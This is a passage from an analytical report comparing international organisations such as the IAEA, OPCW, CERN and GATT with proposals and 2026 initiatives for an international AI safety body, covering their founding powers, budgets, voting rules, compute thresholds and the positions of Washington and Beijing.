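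The opposing view is that the network depends on the goodwill of governments and the consent of companies. The events of September support this view, because a White House request was enough to interrupt access for the world's best-funded institute, which is in the country that coordinates the network. Unlike the nuclear agency, whose Statute already allowed it to accept tasks from another treaty, the network has no legal existence. Before a treaty could assign such tasks, governments would have to found a body that could accept them.

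Strong national institutes could make an international agency less likely. EURATOM's members preferred their own inspectors to the nuclear agency's, and a government that trusts its own testers may see little need for international ones. Cooperation already seems to be forming more around Britain than around the network. The British institute signed an agreement with Australia's in May 2026. In November Britain and Norway, which is not in the network, agreed to explore sharing test methods and knowledge of AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

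The sceptical view fits the record better so far. The network has accumulated useful methods and working relationships, but no authority. More meetings, guidance documents and statements of intent would not change that assessment much.

A written commitment on access would strengthen the network. The United States could promise that at least one foreign institute may test each major model before release, with a fixed limit on any delay and a duty to give reasons. Countries could also recognize each other's test results, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Brussels would accept a test run by the Singaporean institute instead of demanding its own. Developers would then face fewer duplicate tests, and recognition might be easier to negotiate than access.

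Even a small shared budget would matter if members contributed under a formula and the money paid for a few staff who answered to all of them. A rule for making decisions over one member's objection would also matter, because a network that works only by consensus can't correct its largest member. China's entry would be the largest change, but the American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes it unlikely.

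Members could also monitor AI harms and safety incidents, which the Seoul statement listed among possible steps. The network keeps no public register of them. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body that would keep one, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A register would not require inspectors or access to unreleased models, but developers would have to report their own failures. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that American developers must do so, but to Washington rather than the network.

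## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten bodies on the five measures. The last column gives the number of years from a body's start to the power or product it is best known for.

| Body and first year | Powers at the start | Money at the start | Members at the start | Rule of change | Years to best-known power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Wide inspection rights on paper, hardly any in use | $5.2 million in 1959, assessed | 70 in 1959 | Board majority for inspection rules, but each state must accept inspectors | 13 (inspection of whole countries) |
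| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 1997 | Routine and challenge inspections | About €64 million in 1998, assessed | 87 | Two-thirds for most decisions, but one vote defeats an amendment | 0 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None, and no organisation | No budget for inspection | Included both superpowers | Consensus | Never (51 so far) |
| CERN, 1954 | To build and run two named accelerators | Compulsory shares of a yearly budget | 12 | Simple majority for most decisions, two-thirds for some such as the budget, unanimity to amend the treaty | 3 (first accelerator) |
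| Intelsat, 1964 | To own and run satellites | Quotas of an estimated $200 million | The United States and mostly its allies | Votes by quota, with an American veto | 1 (first satellite) |
| GATT, 1948 | Tariff concessions, no binding rulings | None of its own | 23 | Unanimity for central articles, consensus in practice | 47 (binding rulings, through the WTO) |
| Ozone treaties, 1985 | Research and exchange of information | No fund for poorer countries until 1990 | The 1987 protocol needed 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | From 1987, two-thirds can tighten limits for all | 5 (agreed phase-out) |
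| Climate panel (IPCC), 1988 | To review published science | Voluntary gifts, about CHF 4 million a year | About 30 | Consensus | 2 (first report) |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | None | None in common | Nine countries and the EU | No published rule, consensus in practice | None yet |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 | To report every year | Staff from existing UN offices | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | General Assembly resolution | 1 (preliminary report) |

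Bodies that make something for their members delivered early. CERN, Intelsat and the two scientific panels each had an accelerator, a satellite or a report within three years. Bodies that restrict their members took anywhere from no time to 47 years to deliver, and the biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors.

The OPCW's delay of zero years counts only from its opening. Governments had already negotiated for about 12 years and prepared for four more, so its first inspection came some 16 years after the talks began. The IAEA gained the task of inspecting whole countries about 16 years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. The OPCW's strong founding bargain moved most of the wait to before the opening and probably did not shorten it. Nuclear inspectors had been visiting single plants since 1962, while nobody inspected chemical plants under the treaty until 1997. However, the chemical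 inspectors began with stronger rights, some of which the nuclear agency still lacks.

### How later powers arrived

Members added powers fastest where the founding text already let a majority do so. The IAEA's Board expanded its inspection rules this way in the 1960s, the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the phase-out dates for ozone-depleting substances, and the OPCW's members gave the organization the power to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. None of these decisions needed ratification by national parliaments.

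Bigger steps usually took a new treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA its largest task, and GATT's members got binding dispute rulings by founding the WTO. Amending existing treaties did much less, except in the Montreal Protocol, where amendments added new chemicals. Some additions bind only the states that accept them, such as the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

Several of these gains came after a shock: the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the OPCW vote after the Salisbury poisoning, and the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals after the discovery of the ozone hole. But no violation set off the IAEA's growth in the 1960s, and the WTO came out of a trade bargain. The exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme was also a shock, but it did not lead to an inspectorate. A shock seems to help most when the great powers agree, or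 when the members of an existing body can act without unanimity.

Gradual growth did not produce a body that could coerce a great power in any of these cases. The IAEA and the OPCW can't force a powerful violator to stop, and the WTO, even at its strongest, left retaliation to the injured country. The one serious attempt to found such a body, in 1946, failed.

### Scores for 76 organisations

Ten well-known cases can't show how common these patterns are. In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) scored 76 international organisations for each year from 1950 (or their creation, if later) to 2010. They measured two kinds of authority on a scale from 0 to 1. Delegation is the authority members hand to bodies that don't represent governments, such as a secretariat or a court. Pooling is how far governments bind one another when they decide together. Each score is an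 average across six areas: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, pursuing members that don't pay, and making policy.

The pooling score starts from the voting rule. Consensus scores 0.33, a qualified majority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. The researchers then reduce the score if states can escape the result, and halve it if a decision binds only those that ratify it. GATT and the ozone protocol are not in the dataset, but the arithmetic shows how they differ. Two-thirds of GATT's members could amend most articles, though only for countries that accepted the change, which would score

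$$0.66 \times 0.5 = 0.33,$$

the same as consensus on a decision that binds everybody. An ozone adjustment also needs two-thirds, but it binds the states that voted no, so it would keep the full 0.66.

Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout the period from 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Some growth is therefore normal. *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations* (Lenz 2018) reports that authority changed in around four in five of the 76 organisations. But the growth was modest, and most of it came after 1992, when the scores were still 0.18 and 0.30. Governments were unusually willing to cooperate in the two decades after the Cold War. A later release of the data, *International authority* (2023), extends the scores to 2019.

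Delegation changed in 49 of the 76 organisations and rose in 44 of those 49. Pooling rose in 37, fell in 12 and did not change in 27. It changed most in the organisations that pooled little at first and hardly changed in the top third, with three exceptions, including the World Health Organization. Hooghe and colleagues conclude that high pooling generally results from the initial design. The IAEA is among the organisations that pool most.

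This fits the ten cases fairly well. The IAEA, the OPCW and the ozone parties all grew by using voting rules that their founders had written, whereas GATT's members let theirs lapse. If the pattern holds, a body can start with few staff powers and gain more later, but is much less likely to gain majority voting later.

There are exceptions, such as OTIF, a rail transport organisation whose pooling score rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. The International Maritime Organization, which sets shipping rules, used to need two-thirds of its members to ratify a new rule, and this became harder as countries with few ships joined. Since 1972 it has been able to presume that members have ratified unless they object by a deadline. Governments can therefore loosen the procedure for changing rules, although shipping standards are less contentious than weapons.

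Hooghe and colleagues also found almost no link between an organisation's median level of delegation and how much its delegation changed. Delegation, they write, "does not appear to feed on itself", although Pierson's account of path dependence might lead one to expect that organisations with more authority would gain still more. The finding counts against the hope that a small body will gain authority just by existing, though a median over several decades is an imperfect guide to how much authority a body had at the start.

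The wording of the founding purpose seems to matter more. Mercosur in South America and NAFTA in North America both began in the early 1990s to free trade between neighbours, and Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022) use them in *Discovering cooperation* as an example of how sharply delegation can diverge afterwards. They hypothesise that an open-ended founding contract lets members take up new problems as they arise, which creates a demand for more delegation, and they expect the effect to depend on the members' political regimes. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* reports a related result for regional organisations. As the European Union gained authority, organisations with open-ended commitments tended to delegate more too, but those with a fixed purpose did not. The IAEA's broad Statute gave it the same advantage, letting it take on tasks from other treaties.

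All these scores measure formal rules. The IAEA scores high, but it did not get its inspectors into North Korea. Hooghe and colleagues' list of 76 organisations also omits the OPCW and the IPCC. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argues more generally that looking only at whether an organisation exists, gains members or revises its charter misses subtler changes inside it.

### Bodies that stall or die

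An organisation can also keep its charter and offices and achieve very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie*, Gray (2018) looked for this in 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and a common language. If it was active but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a zombie. If a yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive, she counted it as dead. Across all the years, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

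The trade test is rough because war or bad roads can hold trade down whatever the secretariat does, and an organisation may be good at something other than trade. ECOWAS, a West African economic bloc, achieved little on trade but turned to security in 1990 and built a peacekeeping system that many regard as Africa's most effective. Gray tried to allow for such shifts, and her main results held.

Organisations were more likely to stay alive if their staff could act without asking member governments first and if their headquarters was somewhere talented people would want to live. The measure of a location's appeal was the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for hard postings (nothing in Brussels, 50% in Freetown). Some of the link between staff autonomy and survival may run the other way, since governments are more likely to leave staff alone in an organisation that already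 works.

Ambitious founding aims did not protect organisations from dying. Gray ranked the aims from a free-trade area up to a monetary union. In one of her three main models, more ambitious organisations were more likely to be dead, though the result was only weakly statistically significant. The other two showed no clear effect. This is slight evidence against grand plans, and because it concerns what founders promised, we can't infer much from it about bodies whose founders also supplied the money and staff.

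Many international organisations also close altogether. Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 intergovernmental organisations with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 lasted less than ten. Organisations with many members, worldwide reach or technical work were more likely to survive. Size is partly a result of success, because successful organisations attract more members, so the link between size and survival is only limited evidence against starting with a few members.

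Of the 218, states replaced 61 with a successor and merged or absorbed about 40 into another body. Besides founding a strong body or letting one grow, governments can therefore close a weak one and start again, as they did with GATT. But *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

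Only four of the 218 ended because their founding treaty expired. Koremenos's finding that uncertain governments favour fixed terms is weaker support for using them in AI institutions than it seems, because her sample covers agreements in general, and fixed terms are a bigger burden for a body with staff, buildings and members who rely on it. CERN's founders put an expiry date on the planning council, where it was least disruptive because nobody had yet built an accelerator.

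### Starting with the willing

A small start can also mean few members with strict obligations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observe that multilateral organisations grow over time, and they argue that governments can gain by admitting members in order of their preferences. Normally a wider membership means shallower commitments, because the least willing state holds the others back. If the most willing states found the body and admit others later, the commitments can stay deep because the rules make them hard to change. Theorists call this a structure-induced equilibrium.

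Suppose five states would like to cut some harmful activity by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and every member of an international body must agree to any change in the common cut, which starts at zero. If all five found the body together, they settle on 2, because the least willing state objects to anything higher. If the two most willing states found it alone, they settle on 8. The other three can then join at 8 or stay out, but they can't lower the common cut because the founders would refuse.

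Whether they join depends on what membership is worth to them. Say that a state loses one point for each unit between the level it faces and the level it prefers, and that a state outside commits to nothing. Let $p$ be its preferred level and $m$ the extra value of membership, such as market access or financial help. For the three latecomers, joining pays if

$$8 - p \;\le\; p + m, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \ge \frac{8-m}{2}.$$

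With no extra benefit, the state that prefers 6 joins, the state that prefers 4 is indifferent, and the state that prefers 2 stays out. Once $m$ exceeds 4, all five join and are committed to 8 instead of 2.

Downs and colleagues examined their claims using data from the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The ozone protocol also shows how governments can raise $m$. Its trade bans made staying out more expensive for South Korea, and the Multilateral Fund made joining cheaper for China and India. New WTO members have to accept nearly all the existing agreements in return for access to other members' markets.

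The order of admission matters because, under unanimity, each new member can also stop the founders from tightening the rules. If the second founder comes to want a level of 10 only after the third state has joined, that state can block the change. Under majority voting, the three least willing states could instead lower the level from 8 to 6 once all five had joined. Founders who expect to learn a lot in the first few years would do better to raise the level before they admit reluctant states.

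A more serious problem arises when the reluctant states are the ones whose conduct matters most. Suppose the state preferring 2 accounts for 80% of the harmful activity and the other four for 5% each. If it stays out while the others commit to 8, the average commitment, weighted by activity, is $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$. A weak agreement that included everyone would give 2. In this example, the ambitious group does better only if it accounts for more than a quarter of the activity, and it needs a larger share if the activity can move to the state that stayed out.

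Several of the institutions could do little without particular states. A chemical weapons treaty without the United States and Russia would have destroyed very few weapons, and the International Trade Organization was not worth having without the United States. Frontier AI looks more like these cases than like a laboratory, which any willing group of states can build, since nobody signed the 2026 call on behalf of the United States or China. The willing states could still agree on common testing or reporting, which might be useful to outsiders, but limits they adopted on their own would not apply to most of the leading developers.

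### The cases that are missing

The cases people discuss are mostly organisations that survived. An organisation is counted only if it opened, so the 561 organisations counted leave out Baruch's proposed nuclear authority, the proposed trade organisation and the biological weapons inspectorate proposed in 2001. Counts of failed organisations therefore understate how often ambitious plans fail.

Small bodies that never grow are easy to overlook too, because the 561 leave out any without a permanent office and a regular budget. That would exclude the network of AI safety institutes, an informal body with no treaty and no staff of its own. According to the abstract of *Informal organizations over time* (2024), one of the main attractions of such bodies for governments is that their design limits how much authority members can delegate to them. If that applies to the network, its lack of powers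 may be what its members wanted rather than an early stage of growth.

An invented example shows how much the failed attempts matter. Suppose governments have attempted 100 grand founding bargains and 100 small starts. Twenty of the grand bargains succeed, and all twenty produce strong bodies. Ninety of the small bodies open, and ten of them become strong. Two-thirds of today's 30 strong bodies therefore began strong. Among the bodies that opened, 100% of the grand ones and 11% of the small ones became strong, but the rates per attempt are 20% and 10%. The small starts also leave 80 weaker bodies, some useful and some zombies, while the 80 failed grand plans leave nothing. Nobody has a list of all the failed attempts, so nobody knows the real rates.

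States also tend to create strong bodies for easy problems. CERN's members all wanted an accelerator and had to give up little they valued except money. Gray cites research arguing that states mostly join organisations whose rules ask for what they would have done anyway. If so, the agreement behind a strong founding bargain also explains much of the later success, and copying the design without the agreement won't work. Selection can also make strong bodies look less effective than they are, because states that find cooperation difficult have more reason to give a body independent staff, and a body with a harder job will have more failures.

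Comparisons within one body avoid some of this problem because the subject and most of the members stay the same. The IAEA grew in the 1960s under unchanged voting rules, which suggests that the great powers' wishes, rather than its design, drove the growth. The OPCW's 2018 vote suggests that design does matter, since the Geneva talks on biological inspections had no way to outvote an objector. That comparison is imperfect, though, because a two-thirds vote in Geneva would have let the majority adopt the protocol in 2001 but not send inspectors to American laboratories.

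## Proposals for an international AI agency and how each would begin

Two academics proposed an international AI organisation in 2018, eight years before a group of national leaders asked for one. Most later designs copy an existing body, usually the IAEA or CERN, but they differ widely in how much of the new organisation would have to exist on the first day.

### Three early ideas

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith, proposes that governments quickly and informally found an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It would start as a forum where states compare policies and draft non-binding standards, and members could give it a firmer legal basis later. Governments would risk very little by joining. The network of AI safety institutes began in much the same way, and its members have not yet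 given it a firmer legal basis.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Any project above some threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. They expected this to happen in stages, with companies first adopting parts of the future rules voluntarily and individual countries then writing them into law. They did not say who would belong to the authority, who would pay for it or how members would change its rules.

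Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only organisation in the world able to develop advanced AI, because its member states would ban such work everywhere else. MAGIC would therefore need a laboratory, state funding, very tight security and a worldwide moratorium at about the same time. A ban that missed one leading country would give that country the lead. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately set aside whether governments would agree. Although people often group MAGIC with a "CERN for AI", it is closer to the nuclear authority that Baruch proposed in 1946 than to CERN, whose members remained free to build their own accelerators.

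### Belfield's incremental route

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks governments can reach an ambitious system by modest steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which he released more widely in July 2025, describes four institutions: national regulation, an International AI Agency, an agreement on advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

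National rules would come first, requiring companies to tell their government about very large training runs, security measures, data centres and safety tests. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before training starts, and eventually require companies to get permission. To catch hidden training runs, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor wouldn't need to see the work itself.

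The international agency would then check that countries enforce such rules. On its first day it would be little more than the existing network. Governments would first test frontier models, strengthen the network and use the AI summits to agree on safeguards. They would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres only after that.

Most of the pressure to join would come from restrictions on chip imports. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members worked similarly. Belfield's agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add records of who holds it, random audits and security features in the chip itself. However, Belfield builds the agreement on American export controls, so the US government would have much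 control over who gets chips, at least early on. The threat of losing imports is also weakest against China, which already faces those controls and makes chips of its own.

Belfield's joint project would start with a pilot among allies, who would increase investment according to the results. It would leave agreements with adversaries until last, so it has the same limitation as the Intelsat model.

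Belfield expects governments' existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Hooghe and colleagues found almost no tendency for organisations with more delegated authority to gain still more. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order behind some of Belfield's national rules. The institutes have taken the early steps by running joint tests, but they have no common position on safeguards. Belfield says the process may take decades, so two years of slow progress can't refute him.

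### Treaties that limit computing power

Most treaty proposals would regulate a model according to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and inspectors can count the chips that supply it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the compute levels at which different proposals would start to regulate. For scale, Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

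| Proposal | Regulation starts at | GPT-4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | $10^{21}$ FLOP | 20,000 times |
| Bilge | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 200 times |
| Trager and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 20 times |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Twice |

The lowest of these thresholds would have covered GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 with about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Some proposals add a higher tier. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP and would ban all training above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, slightly more than the amount used to train GPT-4. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues prefer a framework convention that sorts models by risk instead of compute. A joint laboratory would build models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could build those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards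 existed.

Scholefield and her co-authors propose their own conditional treaty. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. The safety institutes would oversee the audits together and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Member governments already fund the institutes, so much of the staff and money would be in place on the first day. The power to pause development would be new, and it would have to withstand requests like the one from the White House that interrupted Britain's access to models in September 2026.

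The power to pause would also depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. If developers must show that a model is safe, as Miotti and Wasil argue, an honest institute might have to stop every model above the line. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, they need evidence that would persuade a sceptical minister. Righetti suggests working backwards from such evidence, for example a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A biology exam score would not be enough, because a model can pass the exam without being much help in a laboratory.

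The rule for changing a limit on training compute matters more than the rule of change in most treaties, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a fixed limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that once took $27 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 took. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but in a year it would become three times as loose. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, and in two months the limit would loosen by only about 20%. A treaty that needs national ratification for each change could not keep up with either timetable, so the parties would need something like the ozone treaty's adjustment clause.

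*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to be catastrophic. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor those above $10^{22}$. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to monitored facilities.

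The cluster rule supports the training limit. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in training, so 16 of them running without a break would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about two years, to reach the limit. A developer with one small hidden cluster would therefore make slow progress.

The MIRI treaty requires the most at its founding, because both leading states would have to join, accept limits on their own companies and let others track their chips before it could do much. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Like Baruch's plan, it clearly describes what full control would require, but shares the weakness of depending on rivals agreeing to everything at once.

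### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Of these bodies, only the World AI Cooperation Organization has a signed founding agreement. Representatives of 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state news agency describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that will uphold the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

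The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, which matches the full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the car and gadget site Supercar Blondie. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed. Kenya is the only country in both this organisation and the network of AI safety institutes.

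Its main strength at founding was therefore its membership, which can be a poor guide to capacity, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Xinhua's two reports on the founding mention no inspectors, compulsory dues or voting rule, and the stated aims suggest an organisation for cooperation and standards rather than for checking what developers do. In July it had an agreement, a city and founding members, but it is unclear how much staff and money it has gained since.

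Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. His presence gave it some standing beyond China's closest partners.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

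On 21 September 2026, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb called on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

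The call uses cautious verbs. An institution that "enables" verification might only supply methods to national testers, and one that "convenes" states can call a meeting but can't stop a training run. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no testing compulsory. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. Stubb also prefers a body of that kind inside the UN, but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown.

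Early counts of the signatories differ. The launch text from the President of the Republic of Finland lists 22 names, and the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Two of them are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. So 20 countries and the Commission signed at launch, and InfoCom's headline figure of 22 countries is wrong. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission, possibly because another government had joined.

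Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa were among the first signatories, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland were not. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also signed China's agreement in July, so some governments evidently don't see the two efforts as rivals.

Leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up on 28 October (date from Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Experts from interested states will next look at ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania's foreign minister offered his country's help with thematic groups. These groups could begin a preparatory process, but neither account mentions an agreement with an expiry date and a required report, like the one behind CERN's planning council.

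### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, on 9 November. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed alongside governments. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, names the original signatories:

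- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

France was the only one of the six countries that had not signed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch. More countries took part than signed, which explains some of the confusion in early reports. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but none of their countries was among the first signatories. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, points out that Google and Meta did not sign either.

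The list has grown since then. Before the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 17 states and ten developers, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron spoke at the summit of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The difference between 17 and 18 could reflect another signature or one country with two signatories, as Finland had in September.

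The Paris text is more specific than the September call. According to the summary of the French communiqué in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models that builds on the network of AI safety institutes. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories will also study a new mechanism for international cooperation.

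The repository and the evaluation framework could start soon, because the institutes already have methods to share. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. The communiqué also doesn't name a fund or a body to run the repository. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles. That would resemble the trade measures in the ozone treaty and give the call some force. But France can't impose it alone, because the European Union sets its members' trade policy, and dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants.

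### The Bridgetown call

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Accounts of what Guterres asked for differ slightly because he worded the request in two ways. In his address he wanted states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risk with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, dpa-AFX reports. The one-year deadline is his own, and no government has formally accepted it.

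Leaders did not sign the Bridgetown call as they did the September and Paris calls. The summit had no negotiated outcome, and its closing statement is a political appeal from the two hosts. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

Gill says the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres wants national approaches to be compatible rather than identical. Independent testers would examine advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders. Poorer countries need help building their institutions. According to World Bank figures Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

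Guterres also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing statement lists no donors. The target is the largest sum attached to any of the 2026 initiatives, and the money would pay for capacity rather than inspection. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue both the fund and the framework.

| Initiative (2026) | Signatories at the start | Latest count | What it sets in motion |
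|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 29 countries | 29 in July | An organisation in Shanghai |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | 32 countries and the Commission | Expert talks on possible mechanisms |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Common evaluation framework, public repository |
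| Bridgetown call, 23 November | None; two hosts issued it | No list of supporters | Possible talks on a risk framework |

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has taken part in some of these meetings without joining the initiatives. Bessent joined the Paris meeting, and Gill expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. At home, President Trump has relied on AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, published that month. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, and the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of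 AI risks* describes it as an agreement mainly on self-regulation.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Both companies have accepted independent evaluation in front of foreign governments, which may matter if the US government again asks them to withhold a model.

The administration also demands that it get first access to new models and that incidents be reported to Washington. Under this approach the United States would still oversee AI, but an international body would have little to do except receive what the United States chooses to share.

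China is friendlier to international organisations, on terms that suit it. It founded one based in Shanghai and stresses access for developing countries. Its government did not sign the September call or the Paris Call at their launches, though organisers expected Chinese experts in Bridgetown. A government also gives up little by supporting a multilateral organisation that has no authority over its country's developers. Whether China would accept such authority is untested.

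After Trump met Xi in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and has not adopted the American name. An incident channel includes no limits or verification. Still, the IAEA's inspection rules grew fastest once Moscow and Washington agreed on them, so a narrow bilateral dialogue may affect an agency's prospects more than another 30 signatures would.

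### The objection to the nuclear model

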